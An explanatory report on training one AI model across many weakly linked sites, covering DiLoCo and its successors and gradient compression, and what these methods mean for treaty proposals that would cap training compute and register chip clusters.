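# Training one AI model across many weakly linked sites: the efficiency cost and the case of covert compute

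## Why is a large model normally trained in one place, and why do treaty proposals rely on it?

Training a large AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, is a long computation that adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it does some task well. Developers run it on thousands of specialised processors at once, normally in one building or on one campus, because the processors have to exchange enormous amounts of data throughout the run. Distributed training splits a single run across several places joined only by slower connections. Engineers want this for practical reasons, mainly to do with electricity. It also matters for arms control, because proposals for a treaty on AI training assume that inspectors can find the buildings where training happens. If a state could do the same work in a few hundred ordinary-looking rooms, it might sign such a treaty and break it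 unnoticed. How realistic that is depends on how much computation splitting the run wastes and how well the rooms stay hidden.

### Weights, gradients and FLOP

Training adjusts the numbers in a model called weights, or parameters. For a language model, the training material is text, which software first cuts into tokens (words or pieces of words). In pre-training, the first phase and usually the one that needs the most communication, the model takes in a stretch of text and predicts each next token. The software compares the predictions with the real text and calculates, for every weight, in which direction and how strongly a small change would reduce the error. This full set of corrections is the gradient. It contains one number per weight, so a model with ten billion weights has a gradient of ten billion numbers. The software completes one training step by adjusting the weights slightly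 along the gradient, then moves on to the next batch of text. A large run can have hundreds of thousands of steps.

Training a model consists almost entirely of multiplications and additions, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip, meaning a processor built for AI work, is measured in FLOP per second. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which performs 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on less precise 8-bit numbers. Analysts convert mixed collections of hardware into H100-equivalents.

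Pre-training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens floating-point operations (FLOP). For each token, the forward pass takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or two FLOP, and working backwards from the error to the gradient takes about four more. INTELLECT-1, which Prime Intellect trained over the internet, has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (Epoch AI, 2025) accordingly puts its training compute at 6 × 10^22 FLOP. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports a similar example from the European Commission's guidelines for developers, in which training a model with 3.8 billion parameters on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

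For a "mixture of experts" model, which sends each token through only a small portion of its network, the rule should count only the parameters used for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of this type, has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting every parameter would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times the 3.3 × 10^24 its developer reports. Working back from the reported figure gives about 37 billion parameters used per token. All 671 billion still need updating, though, which makes the model especially awkward to train over a slow connection.

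### What the chips send each other

One H100 running at half its peak 8-bit speed would need more than a century to do the arithmetic for training DeepSeek-V3, so the work has to be split among many chips. The standard method is data-parallel training. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, called a replica, and all the replicas start out identical. At every step, each group computes the gradient for a different share of the batch. The groups then average their gradients over the network, and each applies the average to its own weights, which keeps the replicas identical. Apart from rounding, the result is the same as if one chip had processed the entire batch. Much of the method's appeal is that adding chips speeds up the run without changing the resulting model.

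Each group of chips has to send a large message because a gradient has one number per weight, so a group that has processed ten pages of text sends as much data as one that has processed ten thousand. For a model with 671 billion weights, at 32 bits per number, each group sends about 2.7 terabytes and receives the same amount at every step. Adding chips speeds up the calculation but doesn't reduce the amount of data each group has to send.

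The time needed to send the message depends on bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second. Links inside a modern data centre run at 400 gigabits per second (Gbps) or more. A typical home connection uploads at around 60 megabits per second (Mbps), nearly seven thousand times slower. Epoch AI estimated how long it would take to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 over such connections without changing the method. Each update would require sending 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits, which takes about 8 days at 60 Mbps. Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

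Very little of that time is spent on calculation. Dividing DeepSeek-V3's reported compute by the number of updates gives 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP per update, which 16 H100s at half of peak speed would finish in about 15 minutes. A hundred such groups sharing the batch would need nine seconds, then sit idle for 8 days while the gradients travelled. Sending the same gradients would take nearly two minutes even over a single 400 Gbps link. Real clusters are faster because they split the load across many of these links. Epoch AI also calculated that at 60 Mbps, with ten minutes per exchange, the largest model that fits has about 600 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

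The 5,000-year figure assumes the standard recipe, in which the groups exchange 32-bit numbers after every step. Developers can change both the precision and the frequency, but the figure explains why those who use the standard recipe keep their chips together.

There are lesser reasons too. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman writes that one location lets the same staff maintain all the hardware and lets chips share memory, which makes it easier for a run to recover when some chips fail. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI.

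### Three settings that are easy to confuse

People use "distributed" or "decentralised" training for at least three quite different arrangements, and evidence about one often turns up in arguments about another.

Large companies link a few very big data centres with dedicated fibre. Microsoft and Google are among those building connected sites that each draw on the order of a gigawatt. According to Epoch AI, they do this because it is easier to supply power to ten one-gigawatt sites than to one ten-gigawatt site. Rahman cites an earlier Epoch AI study that sketched a network of 23 large data centres, connected by 4,800 km of fibre and drawing 10 GW in total, or over 400 MW per site on average. Sites this large are conspicuous, so spreading a training run across them would not hide it.

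A second arrangement joins many small clusters over ordinary internet lines. Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research have openly trained models in roughly this way. A state hiding its chips would also choose this arrangement. In Rahman's model of such an evader, each site has computing power equal to at most 16 H100s and a 100 Mbps internet connection with a delay of a tenth of a second.

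Volunteers can also lend their own machines. The best-known precedent is Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins move and that reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that a network of that speed could complete a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, if it could be kept busy with training. Volunteers' machines differ from one another, have little memory and drop out without notice, and a stranger may send in false results. A single owner mostly avoids these problems.

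Epoch AI considers decentralised training technically feasible but concludes that decentralised developers are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. It bases this mainly on how many chips such projects could attract, using Folding@home and the Bitcoin network as comparisons. A state that already owns chips, or can buy them, doesn't need to recruit volunteers, so the forecast is very little evidence about what it could do. Similarly, a successful run across two gigawatt-scale sites on private fibre is weak evidence that training would work across a hundred rooms on 100 Mbps lines.

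### Why limits on compute depend on concentration

Governments worried about dangerous AI would presumably prefer to regulate what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives this as its reason for relying on compute, which people can at least define and measure. Both this paper and Rahman's come from MIRI.

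Compute also helps regulators because it leaves physical traces. AI chips are expensive and specialised, few companies can make them, and a frontier training run takes thousands. Running that many in one place requires a large building and a lot of electricity. Rahman argues that frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden, because grid monitoring and satellite images will show them.

This is less certain for smaller sites. Scher and colleagues think that sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate sites of around 10,000. They call it unclear whether sites of 1,000 could be found, and expect that finding sites below 100 may be quite difficult. The paper doesn't test these judgements, but it is hard to dispute that smaller sites are harder to find. Governments can easily check whether a few enormous sites follow a rule, but checking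 thousands of small ones is much harder.

At the end of 2025, most of the world's AI chips were outside the biggest data centres. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the largest single data centres each held about 300,000, or less than 2 per cent. Frontier training has nonetheless stayed at sites an inspector can see because it needs fast links between chips.

### The thresholds

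Two laws now impose duties on developers of models trained with more than a given amount of compute. One is the EU's AI Act, under which a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". The Commission can amend that threshold as the technology changes (European Commission, *Article 51*). The developer must notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, and report incidents (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). A lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to determine whether a model counts as general-purpose (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

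California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). DLA Piper (2025) notes extra requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. It requires transparency and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million.

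Neither law bans training runs, whatever their size, or requires anyone to register a chip cluster. A US executive order in effect from October 2023 to January 2025 came closer. It used the same 10^26 figure for models and also called for reports on very large clusters. A proposed rule for carrying out the order defined these as clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second with links above 300 Gbps. That speed equals around 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision.

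The proposal by Scher and colleagues goes much further. It is a draft treaty that they imagine the United States and China leading, with numbers they describe as best guesses that need more study. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Further training of existing models would be capped at 10^23, because by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 and the weights of many would be public. The ban would cover models well short of today's frontier, including DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues defend this as a margin for error, since nobody knows what scale is dangerous and better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given ability about threefold each year. If that continued, the size of cluster worth monitoring would have to shrink at the same rate, which is one reason they also want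 to restrict AI research.

The last column of the table shows how long 16 H100s would take to reach each threshold at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed. Scher and colleagues give the figures for 10^22 and 10^24, and multiplying these gives the others.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Consequence above it | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues, proposal | Approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
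| 10^23 | Scher and colleagues, proposal | Ban on further training of existing models | 73 days |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues, proposal | Ban on any training run | 2 years |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, in force | Notification, risk assessment, incident reports | 20 years |
| 10^26 | California SB 53, in force | Transparency and incident reports | 200 years |

As of late November 2026, there is no sign of an international agreement that limits training compute or obliges states to declare their chips. The closest developments fall well short of that. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

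In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from their talks mentioned the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The next day, UN talks on autonomous weapons ended with countries agreeing to two more years of discussion but not committing to binding rules (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

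The political prospects for an actual cap look even worse. Trump rejected a slowdown in September. Hsiao (2026) reports in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* that the executive who had proposed that the AI industry pace itself concedes a limit both countries could verify may not be achievable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their treaty does not exist. The treaty is still a draft, so for now covert training cannot breach it.

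### The cluster limit and its bandwidth test

The draft by Scher and colleagues is the strictest so far, and it openly relies on concentration. A limit on FLOP alone would be hard to enforce, since an inspector cannot see a training run from outside. The draft therefore pairs the limit with a registration threshold for hardware. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, each state would have to place every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility and submit a register of them all.

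The limit of sixteen H100s is a compromise. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the limit would rarely affect hobbyists, and a lower one would be even harder to police. As the last column of the table shows, anyone who stays below the limit can pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years of continuous running to reach the banned level.

That argument works for a single cluster, but fifty clusters of 16 H100s could together reach 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks if they pooled their work without loss. The treaty therefore also has to define when separate machines count as one cluster. Under the draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they share a physical location, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 Gbit/s, or if someone has networked them "to perform workloads together".

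MIRI chose 25 Gbit/s as a speed slower than the connections between AI servers and faster than almost any internet line outside a data centre, according to its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). This threshold works well against the standard training method. Over a 25 Gbit/s link, Epoch AI's example would take about half an hour per update and nearly 13 years in all. It would take even longer over a slower link.

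As written, the third test already bans a network of small hidden sites, whatever the speed of their connections. MIRI worries that this would be hard to prove, because an operator caught with 16 chips and a household internet line could deny that the chips were part of anything larger. MIRI has since added a memory limit to the definition of a cluster. The bandwidth test works only while training needs fast links, and methods such as DiLoCo, in which each site trains alone for many steps before exchanging anything, could in theory work with less than 100 Mbps.

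## How does DiLoCo train one model across slow links?

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, cuts the traffic between sites by having each one train its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanges. Sites that exchange once every 500 steps send one five-hundredth of the data that the standard method needs. Google DeepMind published DiLoCo in 2023, but most of its parts are older. Mathematical theory still only partly explains why it works so well.

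### Where the idea came from

DiLoCo builds on local SGD. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard step-by-step training method, with each gradient computed on a random sample of the data. In local SGD, several workers run SGD separately. Every H steps, they average their weights and all restart from the average. With H = 1, this is the same as data-parallel training. With the largest possible H, the workers average only once, at the end of training.

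Practitioners had used such schemes for years without knowing whether ten workers trained a model ten times faster than one. Data-parallel training benefits from extra workers because averaging ten noisy gradients cuts the variance of the noise tenfold. Workers in local SGD compute their gradients at different weights, so this argument holds only if their weights stay close together. *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* (Stich, 2018) proved that they do on strongly convex problems, where the error surface is a single bowl. The workers' average squared distance from their mean is at most 4η²G²H², where η is the step size, G bounds the size of the gradients, and H is the number of steps between synchronizations. Workers can therefore drift apart in proportion to H, and smaller steps keep them closer together.

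Local SGD can therefore match data-parallel training for the same computation, provided H stays below the order of √(T/(Kb)), where T is the number of steps, K the number of workers and b the number of samples each worker uses per step. This limit on H doubles if the run is four times as long and halves if there are four times as many workers. The result assumes that the error surface is a single bowl, which is not true of neural networks, so it is a rough guide at best for language models.

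In 2017, Google researchers led by McMahan published nearly the same procedure under the name federated averaging. They wanted to train on data held on mobile phones without collecting it, so each phone trained the model on its own data and sent back only the weights. In 2021, Reddi and colleagues generalised the averaging step by having a central server treat the average change in the weights as if it were a gradient, so that any standard optimiser can use it.

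Ortiz and colleagues tried local SGD on image classification in 2021 and found that quality suffered with 16 or more workers. They concluded that the method "encounters challenges at scale". *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) applied the 2021 generalisation to language models, with different optimisers and far longer gaps between exchanges.

### One round of the algorithm

A run has M replicas, normally one per site, and repeats the same round until training ends.

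1. Every replica starts from the same shared weights, W.
2. Each replica takes H training steps alone, on its own share of the data. It uses AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which sets the step for each weight from running averages of that weight's past gradients. Inside a site, the chips can use ordinary data-parallel training over their fast links.
3. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the shared weights it started with. The result is its outer gradient, which is as large as an ordinary gradient.
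4. The sites average their outer gradients over the network. This is the only time they communicate.
5. An outer optimiser uses the average to update the shared weights.
6. All replicas load the updated weights and begin the next round.

If W₁ to W_M are the replicas' weights after their H steps, steps 3 to 5 come down to two equations:

Δ = (1/M) × [(W − W₁) + (W − W₂) + … + (W − W_M)]

W_new = OuterOpt(W, Δ)

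The difference is old weights minus new because a gradient, by convention, points towards higher error and the optimiser subtracts it. If OuterOpt simply subtracts Δ, the new weights are the average of the replicas' weights, and the method is federated averaging again. DiLoCo uses Nesterov momentum instead, which keeps a running total v of past differences:

v_new = 0.9 × v + Δ

W_new = W − 0.7 × (Δ + 0.9 × v_new)

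The momentum (0.9) and the outer learning rate (0.7) are the values that worked best in the 2023 tests.

AdamW's running averages stay at each site. Douillard and colleagues tried synchronising them too, but this tripled the data to send and brought no significant improvement. DiLoCo needs more memory than standard training, which stores three numbers per weight (the weight and two running averages). DiLoCo also stores the shared weight and the running total, which makes two-thirds more numbers per weight.

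### A worked example with one weight

Suppose two replicas of a model with a single weight both start at 110. A weight of 0 would fit replica A's data best and 20 would fit replica B's, so the best compromise is 10. In one round of local steps, each replica covers a tenth of the distance to its own target, so A moves to 99 and B to 101. Their differences from the starting weight are 11 and 9, which average 10.

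Plain averaging would move the shared weight to 100. In the first round of DiLoCo the running total is also 10, so the step is 0.7 × (10 + 0.9 × 10) = 13.3 and the new weight is 96.7. The effect grows as the total builds up:

| Round | A ends at | B ends at | Average difference | Running total | New weight, DiLoCo | New weight, plain averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0 | 101.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 96.7 | 100.0 |
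| 2 | 87.0 | 89.0 | 8.7 | 17.7 | 79.5 | 91.0 |
| 3 | 71.5 | 73.5 | 6.9 | 22.9 | 60.2 | 82.9 |

After three exchanges, DiLoCo has covered half the distance to 10 and plain averaging about a quarter. But momentum also makes the DiLoCo weight overshoot if the example continues. It has passed 10 by round six and keeps rising for several more rounds before turning back. In real training, the developers reduce the inner learning rate towards the end, which makes the differences smaller too.

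### Why a weight difference can stand in for a gradient

If each replica uses plain SGD, the weight difference is exactly the learning rate times the sum of the H gradients the replica computed. When H = 1, this is an ordinary gradient scaled by the learning rate. When H is larger, the replica computes each gradient at slightly different weights, but the sum still points in roughly the right direction if the weights have not moved far. AdamW rescales each step, so the weight difference still depends on the gradients, but less directly.

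Strictly speaking, though, the sum need not be a gradient. A gradient is the slope of some error surface, and a path that always runs downhill cannot return to its starting point. *Iterated Vector Fields and Conservatism, with Applications to Federated Learning* (Charles and Rush, 2021) gives an example with two replicas and two weights in which repeated averaging makes the shared weights circle for ever from some starting points. No error surface could produce that behaviour. The paper also identifies cases where a suitable surface always exists, including any model with one weight and any problem where every replica's error is quadratic. The worked example has one weight and quadratic errors, and its average difference is always 0.1 × (w − 10), which is the slope of 0.05 × (w − 10)².

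Language models have no such guarantee. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) use the outer gradient throughout *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, but note that it is generally not the gradient of any function and so is not fully grounded in theory.

The reasons for trusting it are mostly empirical. The circling case needs specially built error functions, and nothing like it has appeared in reported DiLoCo training runs. Douillard and colleagues also measured how closely the outer gradients of different replicas pointed in the same direction. The agreement was higher at 1,000 local steps than at 250, although one might expect replicas that train alone for longer to disagree more. They guess that the random noise of individual steps cancels out over a long stretch and leaves the direction that all replicas share. They also draw on earlier findings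 that averaging models trained from a common starting point often produces a working model, and every DiLoCo round begins from a common starting point.

### Why momentum beats plain averaging

The 2023 team compared several outer optimisers, tuning each one. Plain averaging did poorly, and Adam, a close relative of AdamW, did poorly and was also unstable. Nesterov momentum did best, though the team could only hypothesise why. In *Understanding Outer Optimizers in Local SGD*, Khaled, Kale and colleagues (2025) wrote that as far as they knew nobody had explained this, and gave a partial explanation.

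They start with an outer optimiser that has a learning rate γ but no momentum. On convex problems, after R exchanges, the remaining error is at most some constant times

D²/(ηγRH) + ησ²(1 + (γ − 1)₊)/M + Lη²σ²H

D is the distance from the starting weights to the best weights, η is the inner learning rate, σ² measures the noise in the gradients, and L measures how sharply the error surface curves. The subscript plus means that γ − 1 is replaced by zero when it is negative.

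The first term in the bound is the distance still to cover, the second is noise, and the third is drift between replicas. A larger inner learning rate shrinks the first term faster, but drift grows with the square of that rate. A larger outer learning rate, γ, shrinks the first term just as well without increasing the drift term. It amplifies noise, but the noise term is divided by the number of replicas because averaging cancels part of the noise. The bound holds only up to a limit on γ that tightens as H grows. Below that limit, setting γ above 1, which moves the model further than the average of the replicas, can help.

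Developers rarely set γ above 1, and they don't need to because momentum already enlarges the outer step. When successive differences point the same way, momentum of 0.9 builds up to ten times a single difference, so the effective outer learning rate is γ/(1 − μ), where μ is the momentum. DiLoCo's γ of 0.7 thus gives an effective rate of 7. Nesterov momentum also improves convergence in the analysis by Khaled and colleagues. The distance term shrinks with the square of the number of exchanges, rather than in proportion to the number as with plain averaging, so ten times as many exchanges cut it a hundredfold instead of tenfold. One noise term stays the same whatever the outer optimiser.

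The proofs apply only to convex problems with identical data at every site and plain gradient steps inside each replica, and real DiLoCo runs meet at most one of these conditions. In the same team's experiments on language models with 150 million to 1 billion parameters, however, momentum also consistently beat plain averaging.

Momentum helps even when training is not distributed. Charles and colleagues ran DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, at seven model sizes from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. At every size, its error on held-out text was 0.1 to 0.4 per cent lower than that of standard training. So when DiLoCo with several replicas only matches standard training, the better optimiser may be offsetting some loss from splitting the training.

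### What the 2023 experiments found

The original tests were small. Douillard and colleagues trained models with 60, 150 and 400 million parameters on C4, a public collection of web text, using machines with 16 Nvidia A100 chips each, not all in the same region. The main run trained the 150-million-parameter model for 24,000 ordinary steps, then for 128 rounds of 500 local steps on each of eight replicas.

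They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text (lower is better), and compared DiLoCo with other ways of spending the same compute:

| Run | Compute | Training time | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One replica | 1× | 1× | 16.23 |
| Data-parallel, batch 8 times larger | 8× | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas, H = 500 | 8× | 1× | 15.02 |
| One replica, 8 times as many steps | 8× | 8× | 14.72 |

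DiLoCo beat the larger batch while communicating 500 times less. But the same compute, spent one step after another, gave a better model (last row), and Douillard and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses compute and data less efficiently. The larger batch is also a fairly weak baseline, because batches that large give diminishing returns.

Adding replicas helped less and less. With data sorted by topic so that each replica saw a different kind of text, perplexity was 15.18 with four replicas, 15.02 with eight, 14.91 with 16 and 14.96 with 64. Going from eight replicas to 64 took eight times the compute and lowered perplexity by 0.4 per cent. A state that hid one replica in each of a hundred small rooms would be far beyond the range where extra replicas clearly helped.

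DiLoCo's final quality was about the same whether the data was split among replicas by topic or at random. Starting from random weights, with no ordinary training first, raised perplexity by only about 0.1. The improvement over a single replica was about 7.5 per cent for the 150- and 400-million-parameter models and 4.3 per cent for the 60-million one. Averaging may therefore harm larger models less, but the evidence is weak because the team tested only three sizes, all tiny by current standards, and had tuned its settings on the middle one.

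### How many local steps are too many?

A larger H reduces traffic but gives the replicas more time to drift apart. In the 2023 tests, H ranged from 50 to 2,000. Exchanging more often than every 500 steps improved the model only slightly. At H = 1,000, perplexity was just 2.9 per cent higher than at H = 50, with a twentieth of the traffic.

Later work has mostly used much smaller values of H. Charles and colleagues chose H = 30 for their main experiments. In *LACCO*, Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues (2026) varied H for a 134-million-parameter model on four replicas, and DiLoCo did best between 10 and 30. Its error rose at 45 and kept rising up to 75, the largest value they tried. It also did worse at 5, with the other settings unchanged.

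These seemingly contradictory findings come from very different runs. The 2023 run processed about 270 billion tokens to train a 150-million-parameter model, or roughly 1,800 tokens per parameter. The 2026 runs used 20 per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, which gave them only about 20,000 steps. With H = 500, such a run would have about 40 exchanges. The very long gaps between exchanges in 2023 probably worked partly because the models got far more training than they needed. If so, H = 500 is an optimistic assumption for anyone trying to get the most out of limited chips.

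Even with H = 500, training the largest models over home connections would take too long. Epoch AI's 5,000-year estimate for DeepSeek-V3 would fall to roughly ten years, assuming that DiLoCo works at that size with such long gaps between synchronizations.

### Streaming DiLoCo

In the original method, all the sites send their entire outer gradient at the same moment, and their chips sit idle while the data travels. Total traffic falls by a factor of H, but the peak load on the link is as high as in standard training. In one test by Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, with a 500-million-parameter model on four replicas linked at 0.5 Gbps, each round took about 52 seconds of computing and 49 seconds of sending, so the chips sat idle about half the time.

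*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) makes two changes to the timing of synchronisation. First, it splits the weights into fragments of a few layers each, which take turns to synchronise. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, one synchronises at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between exchanges, so the total traffic is unchanged, but it is sent in smaller, more frequent pieces. For a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment, the peak load is eight times lower.

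Training can also continue while a fragment is being sent. A site sends its outer gradient for the fragment and keeps training. A few steps later the average arrives, and the site applies the outer step to the old shared version of that fragment. The site's own version has changed by then, so it mixes the two, for instance in equal parts. Using only the shared version would discard the steps the site took in the meantime, and using only its own would ignore the other sites' updates.

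A third change, rounding the outer gradients to 4 bits per number, reduces the total traffic further. Using fragments also reduces the memory needed, because the site keeps the extra numbers in fast memory only for the fragment it is exchanging. Douillard and colleagues estimate the extra memory at about 2 per cent for a 100-billion-parameter model.

Model quality stayed close to that of standard training in their tests, which covered models of up to 4 billion parameters but mostly used only two replicas. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 250 billion tokens reached the same error on held-out text as standard training (2.45) while exchanging 11 terabytes instead of 4,418. It scored slightly better on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest ending to a passage, and about two points worse on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. They estimated that training over a 1 Gbps link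 would take under 9 hours, against 1,097 hours for the standard method.

The results for larger models come from simulation. With links of 1 to 5 Gbps, the simulated chips spent 95 per cent of their time computing, for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Standard training needed 100 to 300 Gbps to reach the same share. The required link speed didn't grow with the model, because a larger model takes longer to compute each step, which leaves more time for sending data. The simulation leaves out the links inside each site, however. Even 1 Gbps is also ten times the speed Rahman assumes for a hidden site.

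Douillard and colleagues recommend an overlap of at most five steps because the simulation showed little gain beyond that, although stretching it to ten raised the error by less than 0.2 per cent. The overlap may also depend on the fragments. According to *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), a version with a five-step overlap but no fragments became unstable on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training collapsed after about 900 steps with H = 100, and after about 500 steps with H = 30 and the outer learning rate from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The likely explanation is that fragments limit how much of the model receives an outdated update at any one time.

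Streaming DiLoCo also requires all sites to train in lockstep, a restriction that *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes.

### LACCO and longer overlaps

Sending data during five training steps saves very little time on a very slow link. In the 500-million-parameter test, each step took 1.7 seconds, so five steps cover less than 9 seconds of sending. At 100 Mbps, the full exchange would take about 250 seconds. If it were split into eight fragments, each would still take about 30 seconds to send without compression.

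One remedy is to spread the sending over the whole next round of local steps, but the average then arrives a full round late. In Delayed DiLoCo, each site applies the late average to weights that have since changed, which hurts the model's quality. In Eager DiLoCo, each site replaces its own late contribution to the average with its newest one. This helps, but every site then applies a slightly different update, so the replicas drift apart.

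LACCO, which Kopyshevskiy and colleagues released in November 2026, avoids both problems by keeping two sets of shared weights, a main set and a lookahead set. The sites first train for H steps from the main set. Meanwhile, the average difference from the previous lookahead stage arrives, and they apply it to the main set to produce a new lookahead set. They then train for H steps from the lookahead set while the average difference from the main set is in transit. When it arrives, they average the two differences and use the result to update the main set. Every site applies the same updates, and each update to the main set uses differences from the current pair of weights. The second set needs extra memory, but the sites can move most of it out of the chips' fast memory.

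Among the methods with full overlap, LACCO gave the lowest error at every model size tested, as these results for four replicas and H = 30 show:

| Method | Error, 134 million parameters | Error, 500 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Standard data-parallel | 2.936 | 2.558 |
| DiLoCo (no overlap) | 2.961 | 2.557 |
| LACCO | 2.988 | 2.561 |
| Eager DiLoCo | 3.020 | 2.576 |
| Delayed DiLoCo | 3.117 | 2.675 |

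With 16 replicas, the gap between LACCO and Eager DiLoCo widened (3.154 against 3.445), while LACCO stayed within 1 per cent of ordinary DiLoCo. These comparisons don't include Streaming DiLoCo, so it is unclear whether LACCO or Streaming DiLoCo loses less quality on the same task. The team hasn't tested models above 500 million parameters, and it says LACCO is meant mainly for tightly connected clusters rather than distant sites.

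The measured speed-up over DiLoCo was 1.87 to 1.89 times at 0.5 Gbps, 1.44 times at 1 Gbps and 1.07 times at 5 Gbps. Fully overlapping computing with sending shortens a round from the sum of the two times to the longer of them, so it can at most double the speed. The speed-up at 0.5 Gbps came close to that limit because computing and sending took nearly equal time.

On the 100 Mbps lines that Rahman assumes, the same model with the same settings would spend about 250 seconds sending for every 52 seconds of computing, and fully overlapping the two would speed it up only about 1.2 times. Computing for as long as the sending takes would require about 145 local steps per round, but quality suffers well before that. At H = 75 on the 134-million model, LACCO's error was 3.103 and DiLoCo's was 3.016, both worse than at H = 30. To keep H small on lines that slow, the sites have to send less data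 in each exchange.

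## How can the data that sites exchange be made smaller?

An outer gradient has one number for every weight in the model. A site can send less by using fewer bits for each number (quantisation) or by leaving most of the numbers out (sparsification). Either way, the other sites receive a distorted update. Most recent methods correct much of this distortion with error feedback, in which each site keeps whatever it didn't send and adds it to its next update.

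### Fewer bits per number

Training software normally stores gradients as 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. Rounding to 8 bits leaves 256 possible values, 4 bits leave 16, and 2 bits leave only four, so the choice of values matters. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme that Prime Intellect had also used for INTELLECT-1. Each site calculates the mean and standard deviation of its numbers and divides the range within six standard deviations of the mean into equal bins, four of them for 2-bit rounding. It sends the bin that each number falls in, plus a short table of the average value in each bin, and the receiver replaces each number with its bin's average.

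On a 512-million-parameter model, rounding to 2 bits gave the same error on held-out text as using 32-bit numbers (2.70). With 1 bit the error was 4.79, so training had largely failed. These runs also used sparsification and error feedback, and 2-bit rounding might do worse without them.

Sending 2 bits per parameter instead of 32 makes each exchange 16 times smaller. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each site would still have to send 25 gigabytes per exchange, which takes over half an hour at 100 Mbps.

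### Fewer numbers

The usual way to leave numbers out is top-k selection. The site sends the k entries with the largest absolute values, and the receiver treats the rest as zero.

The receiver also has to know where the entries belong. In a model with 100 billion weights, each position takes 37 bits, while the value itself takes 2. Sarfi and colleagues divide the weights into blocks of 4,096 and choose the largest entries within each block, so each position takes 12 bits. Positions still account for most of the message. For 64 entries out of 4,096, the theoretical minimum is about 7.4 bits per position, and the team has a code that comes close to the minimum for similar block settings. Better coding of positions could shrink messages by perhaps another third.

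Sites could avoid sending the positions of entries by agreeing in advance on a random set to send, but this works much worse than sending the largest entries. When sites sent 3.12 per cent of the entries, the error was 2.98 with random entries and 2.70 with the largest ones.

### Error feedback over two rounds

Suppose a model has four weights and a site may send only the largest entry of each update, rounded to a multiple of 4. Local training changes the weights by 9, 6, −2 and 1 in the first round, and by 8, 6, −2 and 1 in the second.

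| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: change from local training | 9 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| Round 1: sent | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Round 1: stored | 1 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| Round 2: change from local training | 8 | 6 | −2 | 1 |
| Round 2: change plus store | 9 | 12 | −4 | 2 |
| Round 2: sent | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
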